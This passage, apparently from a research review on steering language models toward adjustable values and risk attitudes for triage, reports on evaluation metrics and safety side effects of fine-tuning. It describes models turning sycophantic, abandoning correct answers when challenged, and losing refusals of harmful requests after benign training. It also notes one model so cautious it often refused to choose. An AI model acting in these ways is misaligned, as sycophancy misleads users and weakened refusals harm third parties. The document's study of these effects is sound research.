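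Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order, which differences between the tasks could explain. Wang and colleagues trained models to output only a choice and tested them on lotteries from the generator used in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on worked reasoning and tested at vastly higher stakes. DPO may be better at fitting familiar choices but no better at extending an attitude to unfamiliar ones. When Wang and colleagues offered four options instead of two, accuracy after DPO fell to between 71% and 94%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

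The study also found that prompting, an alternative to training, could set the direction of a risk attitude but not its exact degree in the models tested, all of them small and now dated. Telling the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to be aggressive raised its score on a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance from 26 to 42, and telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 15. But putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't make models follow a particular utility curve any better.

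Wang and colleagues used a questionnaire on five kinds of risk to see whether the trained attitudes extended beyond money. Financial risk-taking changed more than health and safety, ethical, social or recreational risk-taking, as one would expect after training on lotteries.

The model trained to seek risk also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. That would be a serious fault in a medical assistant. A medic who lowers the model's risk aversion wants it to accept more danger for a better outcome, but still needs an accurate estimate of the danger.

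Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, come closer to making risk attitude adjustable, because their prompts describe a persona whose preferences the model should follow. They label each persona as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, generate a good and a bad answer for it, and train with DPO on these pairs. Without this training, models made reasonable choices for a persona in simple cases but did worse in complex economic ones. DPO improved the parameters that describe attitudes to losses.

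A persona is a less direct input than a coefficient, since the model has to infer a risk attitude from a description of someone's life. Stating the attitude itself avoids this inference. The researchers assigned the personas' labels rather than measuring the attitudes of real people. If those labels rely on stereotypes, such as cautious retirees and reckless young men, training will teach the model the stereotypes too.

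### How alignment training changes risk-taking

Training unrelated to gambles can also change a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 language models and found that models with higher ethics or safety ratings tended to be more cautious. They then fine-tuned five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% increase in ethics scores reduced the appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the added caution persisted when the prompt told the model to take risks.

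In one of the paper's tasks, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a bet that loses the stake 67% of the time and wins two and a half times the stake otherwise. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor would stake everything. Some models staked all $10 and others staked nothing. An investor with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a coefficient of 0.01 would stake about $6, whether they had $10 or $1,000. A coefficient that seems moderate for small sums therefore implies extreme risk aversion for large ones.

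The researchers also asked models to forecast companies' investment from their earnings calls. Light or moderate alignment training sometimes improved the forecasts, but too much made the models underestimate how much companies planned to invest. Here too, training for one purpose seems to have affected the models' beliefs as well as their choices.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones, probably because they more often calculate the expected payoff and choose accordingly. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Ouyang and colleagues' result therefore describes the effect of one kind of fine-tuning on a given model, which other parts of training can outweigh.

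Default risk attitudes also depend on the situation. When the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% of that value to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from nothing to about 8%. Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which a risk-neutral model would value at about 9.5 tokens on their scale. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same value in both cases. A developer who adds a risk setting to a model like Kimi K3 therefore can't assume that a given level will produce the same caution with the model's own tokens as with a patient's life.

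### When lives replace money

A risk-aversion coefficient has units, so a value of 0.01 per dollar doesn't determine how cautious a medic should be with lives. Suppose one plan is certain to save two people and another has an even chance of saving five or none. At 0.01 per life, the uncertain plan is worth as much as saving 2.47 people for certain, almost the same as its average of 2.5. At 0.1 it is worth 2.19, and at 0.2 only 1.90, so the recommendation switches to the certain plan somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 per life. A developer could find a medic's coefficient by asking where they would switch in several cases like this.

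Training data need such cases because caution in them means giving up some expected benefit. In the earlier scenario, every positive coefficient favors dividing the six casualties at the illustrative survival chances, so the scenario can't distinguish slight caution from extreme caution.

The shape of the curve raises a moral problem when it is applied to lives rather than money. A second million dollars is worth less to most people than the first, but the same curve implies that saving a tenth person is worth less than saving the first, which few medics would accept. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that disliking risk is different from getting less value from each additional unit, although economic models often combine the two in one parameter.

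The limit that makes CARA attractive for controlling an AI's ambitions is hard to defend when lives are at stake. With a coefficient of 0.2 per life, a plan with an even chance of saving nobody can never be worth more than saving about 3.5 people for certain. The model would therefore choose to save four people for certain over an even chance of saving a thousand. A square-root curve has no such cap, and under it an even chance of saving *n* people is worth the same as saving *n*/4 for certain, but each additional person still counts for less. Another option is to count every life equally and put extra weight on the worst outcomes, for example by applying conditional value-at-risk to the number of survivors.

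Training on money carries over poorly to decisions about lives. In tests by Dhoot and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B chose the CARA answer in 14.7% of questions about lives saved before character training and in 14% to 18% afterward, depending on the description. The smaller Gemma model improved more, from 16% to between 23% and 46%. Part of this weak transfer is intended, because the description limits the model's caution to its own resources and has it follow a user's preferences when acting for that user. A triage assistant always acts for someone else, so its developer would have to change that trait as well as switch the units from money to lives.

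Fatal outcomes may also make a setting harder to train. Mikaelson and colleagues found that when a bad result triggered a stated, irreversible consequence, such as a bridge closing, cautious models made the same choice however the researchers worded the question. When the bad result was only a lower number, the models' choices changed with the wording. A model that treats every possible death as that kind of consequence could ignore a request to accept more risk. Training examples for a low setting would need to show the model accepting a chance of a death to save more people on average, which safety training may have taught it to resist.

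## Testing whether the model follows the target and leaves other values alone

A model can score well on one kind of question and still lean toward one answer, react to a keyword, or change values it wasn't asked to change. Each fault needs its own test. The table lists tests of a single attribute before tests of several, since there is little point in trying several at once if the model can't follow one.

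| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on high and low targets, with their harmonic mean | The model leans one way whatever the target |
| A target that rises step by step | Neighboring levels have the same effect, or the order reverses |
| Levels left out of training | The model has memorized a few settings instead of learning a scale |
| Several attributes at once | One attribute drowns out the others |
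| An irrelevant target | The model reacts to the mere presence of a target |
| Reworded targets and changed question formats | The model relies on a keyword or a familiar layout |
| Scores on other values | Off-target shift |

Two baselines make the results easier to interpret. The original model without a target shows the default behavior, and the original model with the target in its prompt shows how much prompting alone steers it.

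### High and low targets

Suppose a trained model picks the labeled option 95% of the time when the target is high and 40% of the time when it is low. Its average accuracy is 67.5%, which sounds like a moderate success. The harmonic mean, which Hu and colleagues report alongside the two accuracies, is less forgiving:

2 × 0.95 × 0.40 / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.56

A model that guesses has a harmonic mean of 50% across its accuracy on high and low targets. A model that always picks the high option scores zero, although its average accuracy is also 50%. In Chen and colleagues' triage tests, GPT-4o scored 88% on high targets and 22% on low ones, which gives an average of 55% but a harmonic mean of only 35%.

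Developers should calculate the harmonic mean of high-target and low-target accuracy for each attribute before averaging across attributes. Suppose a model ignores the target and picks the high option in 80% of fairness scenarios and 20% of risk-aversion scenarios. Its accuracy averaged over the two attributes is 50% on both high and low targets, which gives a harmonic mean of 50%. The harmonic mean for each attribute separately is 32%. An effect like this probably explains why Hu and colleagues report 43.8% for Llama 2 13B without a target, even though its average accuracies on high and low targets were both close to 50%.

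The share of reversed pairs in which the model gets both answers right is also useful. With accuracies of 95% and 40%, this share must lie between 35% and 40%, well above the level of guessing. The model in the example therefore follows the target in at least a third of the scenarios, and reading those scenarios may show what the others lack.

Yamin and colleagues point out that a poorly controlled model can look acceptable because its default matches the evaluator's preference. Testing at only one target can therefore hide the problem completely. For example, an evaluator who cares about moral desert and tests only high targets would approve the model with 95% accuracy.

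### Steady movement and untrained levels

For a graded target, the developer raises the requested level in small steps and checks that the behavior moves in the same direction. Developers should count ties and reversals as well as calculating a correlation, because the correlation can be high despite them. In Tabach's intensity-word test, the rank correlation between the expected and actual order was 0.845, even though many of the words had identical effects and "considerably" had a larger effect than "substantially", contrary to the expected order.

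Steering can move a value further in one direction than the other. In the prompting tests of *VALUEFLOW*, hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, while conformity barely moved either way. Security mostly moved down because the models already endorsed it strongly by default. A fine-tuned model can have the same limits, so its developer should compare each target level with the default as well as with the neighboring levels.

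Testing at target levels left out of training shows whether the model has learned a scale. A developer might train on 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, then test at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. The correct answer needs to change at different targets in different test scenarios, because otherwise a model that only distinguishes high from low can pass. Suppose the options in one scenario score 0.3 and 0.5 on moral desert, and those in another score 0.6 and 1.0. The correct answer changes at 0.4 in the first scenario and at 0.8 in the second. At a target of 0.6, the model should pick the higher-scoring option in the first scenario and the lower-scoring one in the second. A model that treats everything above 0.5 as "high" would get the second wrong.

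When the model writes advice instead of choosing an option, the test has to measure how strongly the text expresses the value. *VALUEFLOW* found that language models' ratings of this are unreliable. For 48% of texts, different models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models ranked texts against one another instead, disagreement fell to 29% and the results agreed better with human judgments. If text written for a higher target level scores lower than text written for a lower one, the judge may therefore be the cause, and the result is worth checking with people or a second judge.

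### Several attributes at once

Hu and colleagues designed their triage scenarios to test one attribute at a time. To test combinations of attributes, Adams and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing datasets. The moral benchmark uses their seven-level labels for the Moral Integrity Corpus, which cover care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The benchmark requires questions with at least two different answers, and only 2,325 of the corpus's 35,411 questions had them. The other benchmark comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models. It has 10,679 prompts with two answers each, and human ratings of each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its test set contains 500 prompts.

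A target can include any number of these attributes. The correct answer is the one whose labels are closest to the target in Euclidean distance, and ties don't count. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. An answer labeled 0.83 and 0.33 is √(0.17² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.37 from the target, while one labeled 0.5 and 0.17 is about 0.53 away, so the first answer is correct.

Testing every possible target on the 336 moral test questions would take about 40 million model calls, while testing 60 targets takes only about 20,000. Adams and colleagues therefore also drew ten random targets for each possible number of attributes, for a total of 60 on the moral benchmark and 50 on HelpSteer2. They added one target with every attribute at its maximum and one with every attribute at its minimum.

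Their own method, comparative regression, needs no training, so it is the baseline a fine-tuned model has to beat. As in Kitware's triage decision-makers, a language model scores the options and ordinary software makes the choice. Here the model sees all the answers at once, along with five similar scored examples, and writes a reason before each score. The scores don't depend on the target, so the system can store and reuse them when the user changes the target.

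The table gives percent accuracy on the random targets, where guessing would score about 50%. Both methods used five samples from the model.

| Benchmark | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

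Comparative regression did best in every comparison, but its accuracy on moral questions was still below 60%. Using a much larger model barely improved that accuracy, which suggests that the labels may be hard to predict. Small errors in the scores can also change the choice. In the care and authority example, scoring the correct answer one level too low on care and one level too high on authority would put it at a distance of 0.60, and the other answer would be chosen.

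Prompting and comparative regression both became less accurate as the target included more attributes. Prompting fell to chance on HelpSteer2 when the target set all five attributes, and it also declined significantly on the moral benchmark with six. Comparative regression stayed above chance at every number of attributes. It did about equally well when the target set all attributes high and when it set them all low, whereas prompting did worse when they were all low. The value predictor Kaleido was consistent across numbers of attributes but only slightly better than chance. Adams and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned to choose answers for a given target, so whether such a model would beat comparative regression on these benchmarks is unknown.

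An overall score doesn't show which attribute the model neglected. *VALUEFLOW* tested prompts that set several values at once. Similar values combined almost additively, but when values were opposed, the models tended to follow one at the expense of the other. When the models were prompted to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, one value often fell much more than the other. With five values set to +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 dominated, and the negative targets mostly weakened their values without reversing them.

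For triage, a developer can test two attributes in all four combinations of high and low and report accuracy for each combination. In the ambulance case, high moral desert and low continuing care both favor the clerk, while high moral desert and high continuing care favor different patients. A model that is accurate only when both attributes favor the same patient may have learned one attribute and ignored the other. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) similarly tests whether relationships learned from single persona attributes still predict behavior when the description contains more than one.

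### Irrelevant targets, keywords and formats

Next, the developer sets a target for an attribute that has no bearing on the case. If two patients belong to the same unit, have the same status and differ only in their injuries, a fairness target should leave the decision unchanged. A model that samples its answers will sometimes give different decisions on the same question, so the developer should first run the question several times without a target. If 4% of decisions differ between those runs, a 5% change under an irrelevant target is weak evidence that the target affected the decisions.

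An average over irrelevant targets can hide a poor result on one of them. *Principled Personas* (2025) therefore measures robustness by the worst result among personas whose attributes shouldn't matter, such as a first name in a math task. Irrelevant targets may well cause problems in practice, because *VALUEFLOW* found that prompts steered models about as strongly on questions unrelated to the value as on related ones. In open-ended advice, this might only add an irrelevant remark about tradition or loyalty, but in triage it could change which patients get treated.

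Even a relevant target can change a model's answers for the wrong reason. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a word in the instruction may influence the model more than the condition the instruction describes. For example, a model might learn to choose the sympathetic patient whenever the instruction contains "merit", even if the instruction is to ignore merit. To test for this, the developer can express the same target without the word, or use the word in an instruction with the opposite meaning. A model trained on a short fixed tag may also fail on paraphrases because it has never seen them. That matters less if the software always supplies the tag, but the developer should then test the tag with case descriptions that contain the same keyword.

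Wu and Bodhwani also recommend comparing the steered answers with independent human evidence, because an answer can move away from the default without moving toward the target. For moral desert, this could mean asking medics who weigh merit heavily to decide the test cases. If they still put urgency first in some cases, a model that always picks the more deserving patient is wrong, even though it responds strongly to the target.

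The developer can check whether the model relies on the question format by reversing the order of the options, replacing their letters with names and asking for a free-text recommendation. This check is necessary because some of Dhoot and colleagues' risk-averse models did far better or worse when the format changed.

### Separating weak steering from side effects

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) splits steering error into two parts. Miscalibration is moving too little or too far in the requested direction, and side effects are movement in other directions. Applied to triage, a model's choices might average 0.5 on moral desert and 0.5 on continuing care by default. The user asks for 0.9 on moral desert and no change in continuing care, and the model's choices move to 0.7 and 0.6. The model falls 0.2 short of the requested move of 0.4,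 so its miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Its side-effect score is the unwanted movement, 0.1, divided by the total movement, √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22, which gives 0.45.

Chang and colleagues applied this to rewriting text, using formulas to measure features such as reading difficulty and formality. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning to change one of these two features without changing the other. Lower scores are better in every column.

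| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the total error reduced that error by 60% but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model's low side-effect score is misleading because the model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. The side-effect score should therefore be reported together with the total error.

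Their test with two requests at once also needs careful interpretation, because a smaller gap between attributes or groups is good news only if the scores themselves improve. Before training, the model had more side effects when asked to move the features in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal, than when asked to move them together. Training cut this gap from 0.114 to 0.005, but mostly by making the easier requests worse. Their side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those of the harder requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

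### The Value Alignment Tax

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measures how steering a model on one human value changes its other values. The dataset has 29,568 entries, each with a social scenario, a value and an action that either expresses or suppresses that value. Language models wrote the scenarios and actions, and 27 people checked a sample of 54. The tested model judges each action on a five-point scale before and after steering. Chen and Shen convert these judgments into scores for Schwartz's ten basic values.

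The gain is the change in the target value's average score. Dividing another value's average change by the size of the gain shows how much that value moved per unit of gain. For example, if training raises moral desert, the target, by 0.20 and lowers continuing care by 0.05, the ratio is −0.25. This ratio becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero, so developers should report the original changes too.

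Changes can also cancel out in an average. Training on moral desert might raise continuing care in half the scenarios and lower it equally in the rest, leaving its average the same. Chen and Shen therefore calculate how closely the changes in each pair of values correlate across scenarios. They combine these correlations into one number, nVAT, which is higher when more values move together. A higher nVAT counts as worse, even when users might welcome some of the changes.

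In the prompting experiments, nVAT ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, while gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 had similar gains on security (0.07 and 0.08), but nVAT was 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for DeepSeek. The absolute size of nVAT is hard to interpret because the reported figures don't match the printed formula. That formula would always give at least 1, since it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If the reported figures leave out these self-correlations, an nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values' changes.

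Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power. With direct preference optimization, the gain peaked at 0.125 with an nVAT of 0.131. By the end of training, the gain had fallen to 0.109 and nVAT had risen to 0.158, so stopping earlier would have been better on both measures. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain never exceeded 0.029, and four of the six saved versions moved in the wrong direction. The paper's text says the gain was higher with supervised fine-tuning, but its figures show the opposite. The lowest nVAT, 0.099, came from a version with a negative gain, so a low nVAT alone does not show that the training worked.

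These experiments changed a value in one fixed direction. With a steerable model, the developer can score every attribute under a high target, a low target and no target. If the continuing care score differs between high and low moral desert targets in cases where merit is irrelevant, the setting has an off-target shift. If the score differs from the original model's even with no target, training has changed the default behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports side effects at each steering strength as changes from the unsteered model. Doing the same here would also show whether a moderate setting is safer than an extreme one.

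### Predicting which values will move

Testing every attribute against every other takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which pairs to test. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its models and found enough preference data for 49 of them. They trained each of four base models separately on each value, using direct preference optimization with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They also trained versions with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic answers.

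They tested the trained models on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios on average. They measured the effect of training on a value as the change in how often the model supports it, divided by the largest possible change in that direction. If a model originally supports a value 60% of the time and training on another value raises this to 70%, the effect is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A fall to 45% gives −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

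The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training by measuring how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity on examples that support or oppose each value, and reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty.

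A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. That is enough to decide which attributes to test most heavily, but not which ones to skip. The weak result for descriptions also means that triage developers can't safely assume moral desert and protocol focus won't affect each other just because their definitions have little in common.

The same measurements helped predict whether models trained on a combination of values would return to those values after a conflicting reply. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply into the conversation that went against the trained values. Models trained on sets with more similar internal representations returned to their trained values more often (correlation 0.43). Similarity between descriptions again had no significant relationship with the result. All these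 models had fixed values, so the method still needs testing on a model whose user can change the target.

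## What happens to default safety behavior

Anyone who trains a steerable model has to check whether training has changed how it behaves when no target is set, and whether setting a target can make it choose harmful options. These are separate safety questions. A triage assistant, for example, might handle every fairness setting sensibly and still have become more willing to help a stranger write a threatening letter. Whether a target can lead to harmful choices depends largely on which targets users may set. Finding changes in default behavior requires comparing the model before and after training, and most of the evidence on such changes comes from models that have no target setting.

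### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when nothing in the training data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using models that are now long out of date. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave it 330 harmful instructions. Of its answers, 31.8% received the worst possible harmfulness score. Llama 2 also became less safe. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so some of the loss depends on choices the developer makes.

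Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with two small open models and two instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, but by an amount that varied from run to run. After four passes through one dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

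In the same study, harmfulness rose far less when the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The unfamiliar content or style of the new answers therefore seems to matter more than the training itself. A triage developer could have the model phrase the chosen answers itself where possible, instead of using the scenario author's text. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service, became less harmful, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

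In newer results, fine-tuning sometimes weakens default safety behavior and sometimes strengthens it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters for four models on several harmless tasks and asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as harmful. It uses the version of each trained model that did best on its task.

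| Model | Before | Math problems | Science with reasoning | Science, one-letter answers | Reading, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures are misleading. After training on one-letter answers, the Qwen models often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The low figures for yes-or-no training may be just as unreliable. Triage developers will likely run into this problem, since the simplest training record ends in "A" or "B". Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether the replies are coherent and rewriting safety questions in the format of the training task.

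The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. After training on math, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained the same model on the same math problems and reports a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered, but Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery. Work on the Value Alignment Tax found that stopping training early can limit unwanted changes in other values. However, stopping early could also leave a model at its least safe point, so a developer should test the refusals of the exact version it will deploy.

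To explain both the loss and the recovery of refusals, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal. If so, the model may still have most of what it needs to refuse, and restoring refusals could take much less training than teaching them did.

Some methods try to prevent the damage instead. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, then adjusts a new adapter so that it disturbs that difference less. For Llama 3.1 8B on math, it cut the flagged share from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered task accuracy only from 68.5% to 67.8%. For Qwen3 8B on science with reasoning, it raised the flagged share from 5.7% to 9.7% and lowered accuracy, so a fix for one model may not work on another.

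Training on values also has side effects. In earlier examples, models produced slightly more flagged language after reinforcement learning and preferred immediate reward more strongly after risk training. Neither result measures whether a model will help with a harmful request.

### Sycophancy after training on a group's opinions

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* is the most thorough study of side effects from training on values. It tests models for sycophancy in conversations unrelated to the demographic groups whose opinions they learned.

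The training data come from 1,065 survey questions, which a language model rewrote as casual messages to a chatbot. The study used 13 groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, the chosen reply supports the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supports a different one. The researchers trained one adapter per group with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies and another with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they also tried only naming the group in the prompt. Testing all three methods for each group on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters gave 156 conditions.

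The sycophancy tests could not include clues about the user's identity, because a model might otherwise react to who the user seemed to be. The trained models therefore received no persona, the factual questions contained no personal information, and a language model removed Reddit posts that hinted at the writer's group. After this screening, human readers could still infer gender and marital status each in about 18% of the posts they checked, but political leaning in only one of 120.

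Training did fit the models to their groups. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the model picked each answer to new survey questions on which the groups disagree.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7 | 30.3 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 28.0 |

DPO moved models toward their own group and slightly away from the others, so its gain can't come from a general drift toward popular answers. Across all the new questions, DPO improved the match by about 13 percentage points for Democrats but 7 for Republicans, even though both groups had the same number of training pairs. A developer who uses equal amounts of data for high and low targets may find a similar imbalance.

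Higher values are clearly harmful on three of the seven sycophancy measures. The first is the accuracy a model loses when the user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one. The second is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly, is asked "Are you sure?" and changes to a wrong answer. The third is the net drop in accuracy after that challenge, counting both the mistakes the model corrects and the right answers it abandons. The table gives the first two measures as percentages averaged over the 13 groups.

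| Model | Accuracy lost: supervised | Accuracy lost: DPO | Right answers abandoned: supervised | Right answers abandoned: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.9 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 7.3 |

Both methods start from the same model and use the same data, so the training objective is the most likely reason for their different results. DPO caused less harmful change overall and fitted the groups better. Llama is the exception on both measures in the table, and DPO better preserved overall accuracy after the challenge for only two of the four models. The paper suggests that DPO does less damage because its formula ties the model to a frozen copy of itself, but it doesn't test this.

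Supervised fine-tuning also made the models blunter in all 52 cases, by more than a point on a five-point scale, and more accepting of the writer's own account of a quarrel in nearly all of them. DPO left both traits much closer to their original levels.

### Changes that cancel in an average

If a single score combines all the measures, greater bluntness and greater acceptance of the writer's account might cancel out and look like no change. The typical shift on a single measure was twice as large as the average shift when increases and decreases could offset each other. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have looked unchanged on a combined score, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

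An improvement in one behavior doesn't make up for a decline in another. After fine-tuning, a triage assistant might hedge less but more often abandon a correct drug dose when a medic questions it. Less hedging doesn't help a patient who then gets the wrong dose. Each behavior therefore needs to be measured separately, before and after fine-tuning.

Averaging over groups can hide just as much, because opposite shifts cancel out. Training on Democrats' answers made models affirm the writers of Reddit posts more, and training on Republicans' answers reduced affirmation by about the same amount. The two datasets used the same questions with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, so they are effectively reversed pairs split between two adapters. Adapters for high and low moral desert might likewise shift in opposite directions on matters unrelated to merit.

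Some of this movement reflects changed values rather than sycophancy. A model that has learned one group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently without deferring any more to the person describing it. The factual tests avoid this confusion because they compare answers to the same question with and without pressure from the user.

These results may not carry over to a single conditioned model. Each adapter learned only one group's answers, with no opposing examples. In a conditioned model, examples for high and low targets change the same weights. Their side effects might cancel when no target is given, appear only with the target that produced them, or leave a default that differs from the behavior under either target. The study also trained each adapter only once, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

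### The stage of training that sets the default

A model's default opinions seem to come mostly from supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points in their training. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, changed the answers quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, neutral answers barely changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat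 are neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

Preference training came second and changed little when it used standard data. The chosen and rejected answers in such data mostly differ in style and express much the same values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built pairs whose answers take opposite sides. With these pairs, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was the chosen one, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the opposing answer was. Proximal policy optimization, a common method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, had almost no effect in either direction.

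Reversed pairs are designed to contrast values, so they are the kind of preference data that can change a model's default behavior. Developers who use supervised fine-tuning first should also test the default after that stage, because ordinary preference training afterward probably won't repair it. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later analysis of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behavior.

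### A change in refusals that ability tests missed

A training method aimed at one trait can also change a model's refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique for fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach a model a bad habit. The developer adds a vector for the habit to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. Adding the vector means that training does less to build the habit into the weights.

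The researchers trained three models on data that teach hallucination, or making up facts, and varied the strength of the vector from 0 to 3. At full strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61% to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% for Qwen2.5 14B. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or more on every model, so the vector affected refusals far more than the habit it was supposed to prevent. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series and coherence held steady, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in refusals.

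A sycophancy vector had mixed effects on the safety of Qwen2.5 14B. The attack success rate on HarmBench stayed at 48%. On a second benchmark, where lower scores are safer, the score fell from 67% to 61%, but on a third, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the model's safety was unchanged, better or worse.

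The training data made a larger difference than the sycophancy vector did. With no vector, Llama complied with 8% of HarmBench requests after training on sycophancy data and 61% after training on hallucination data. Much of the hallucination vector's apparent benefit may therefore come from undoing damage caused by the data. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 53-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. This matters for triage because training on examples of one attribute can weaken refusals even if the attribute has no obvious connection to them.

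Such connections are also hard to predict. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered models by changing their internal activity, without fine-tuning, and measured nine kinds of safety-related behavior. Steering meant to reduce hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

### Mixing in examples without a target

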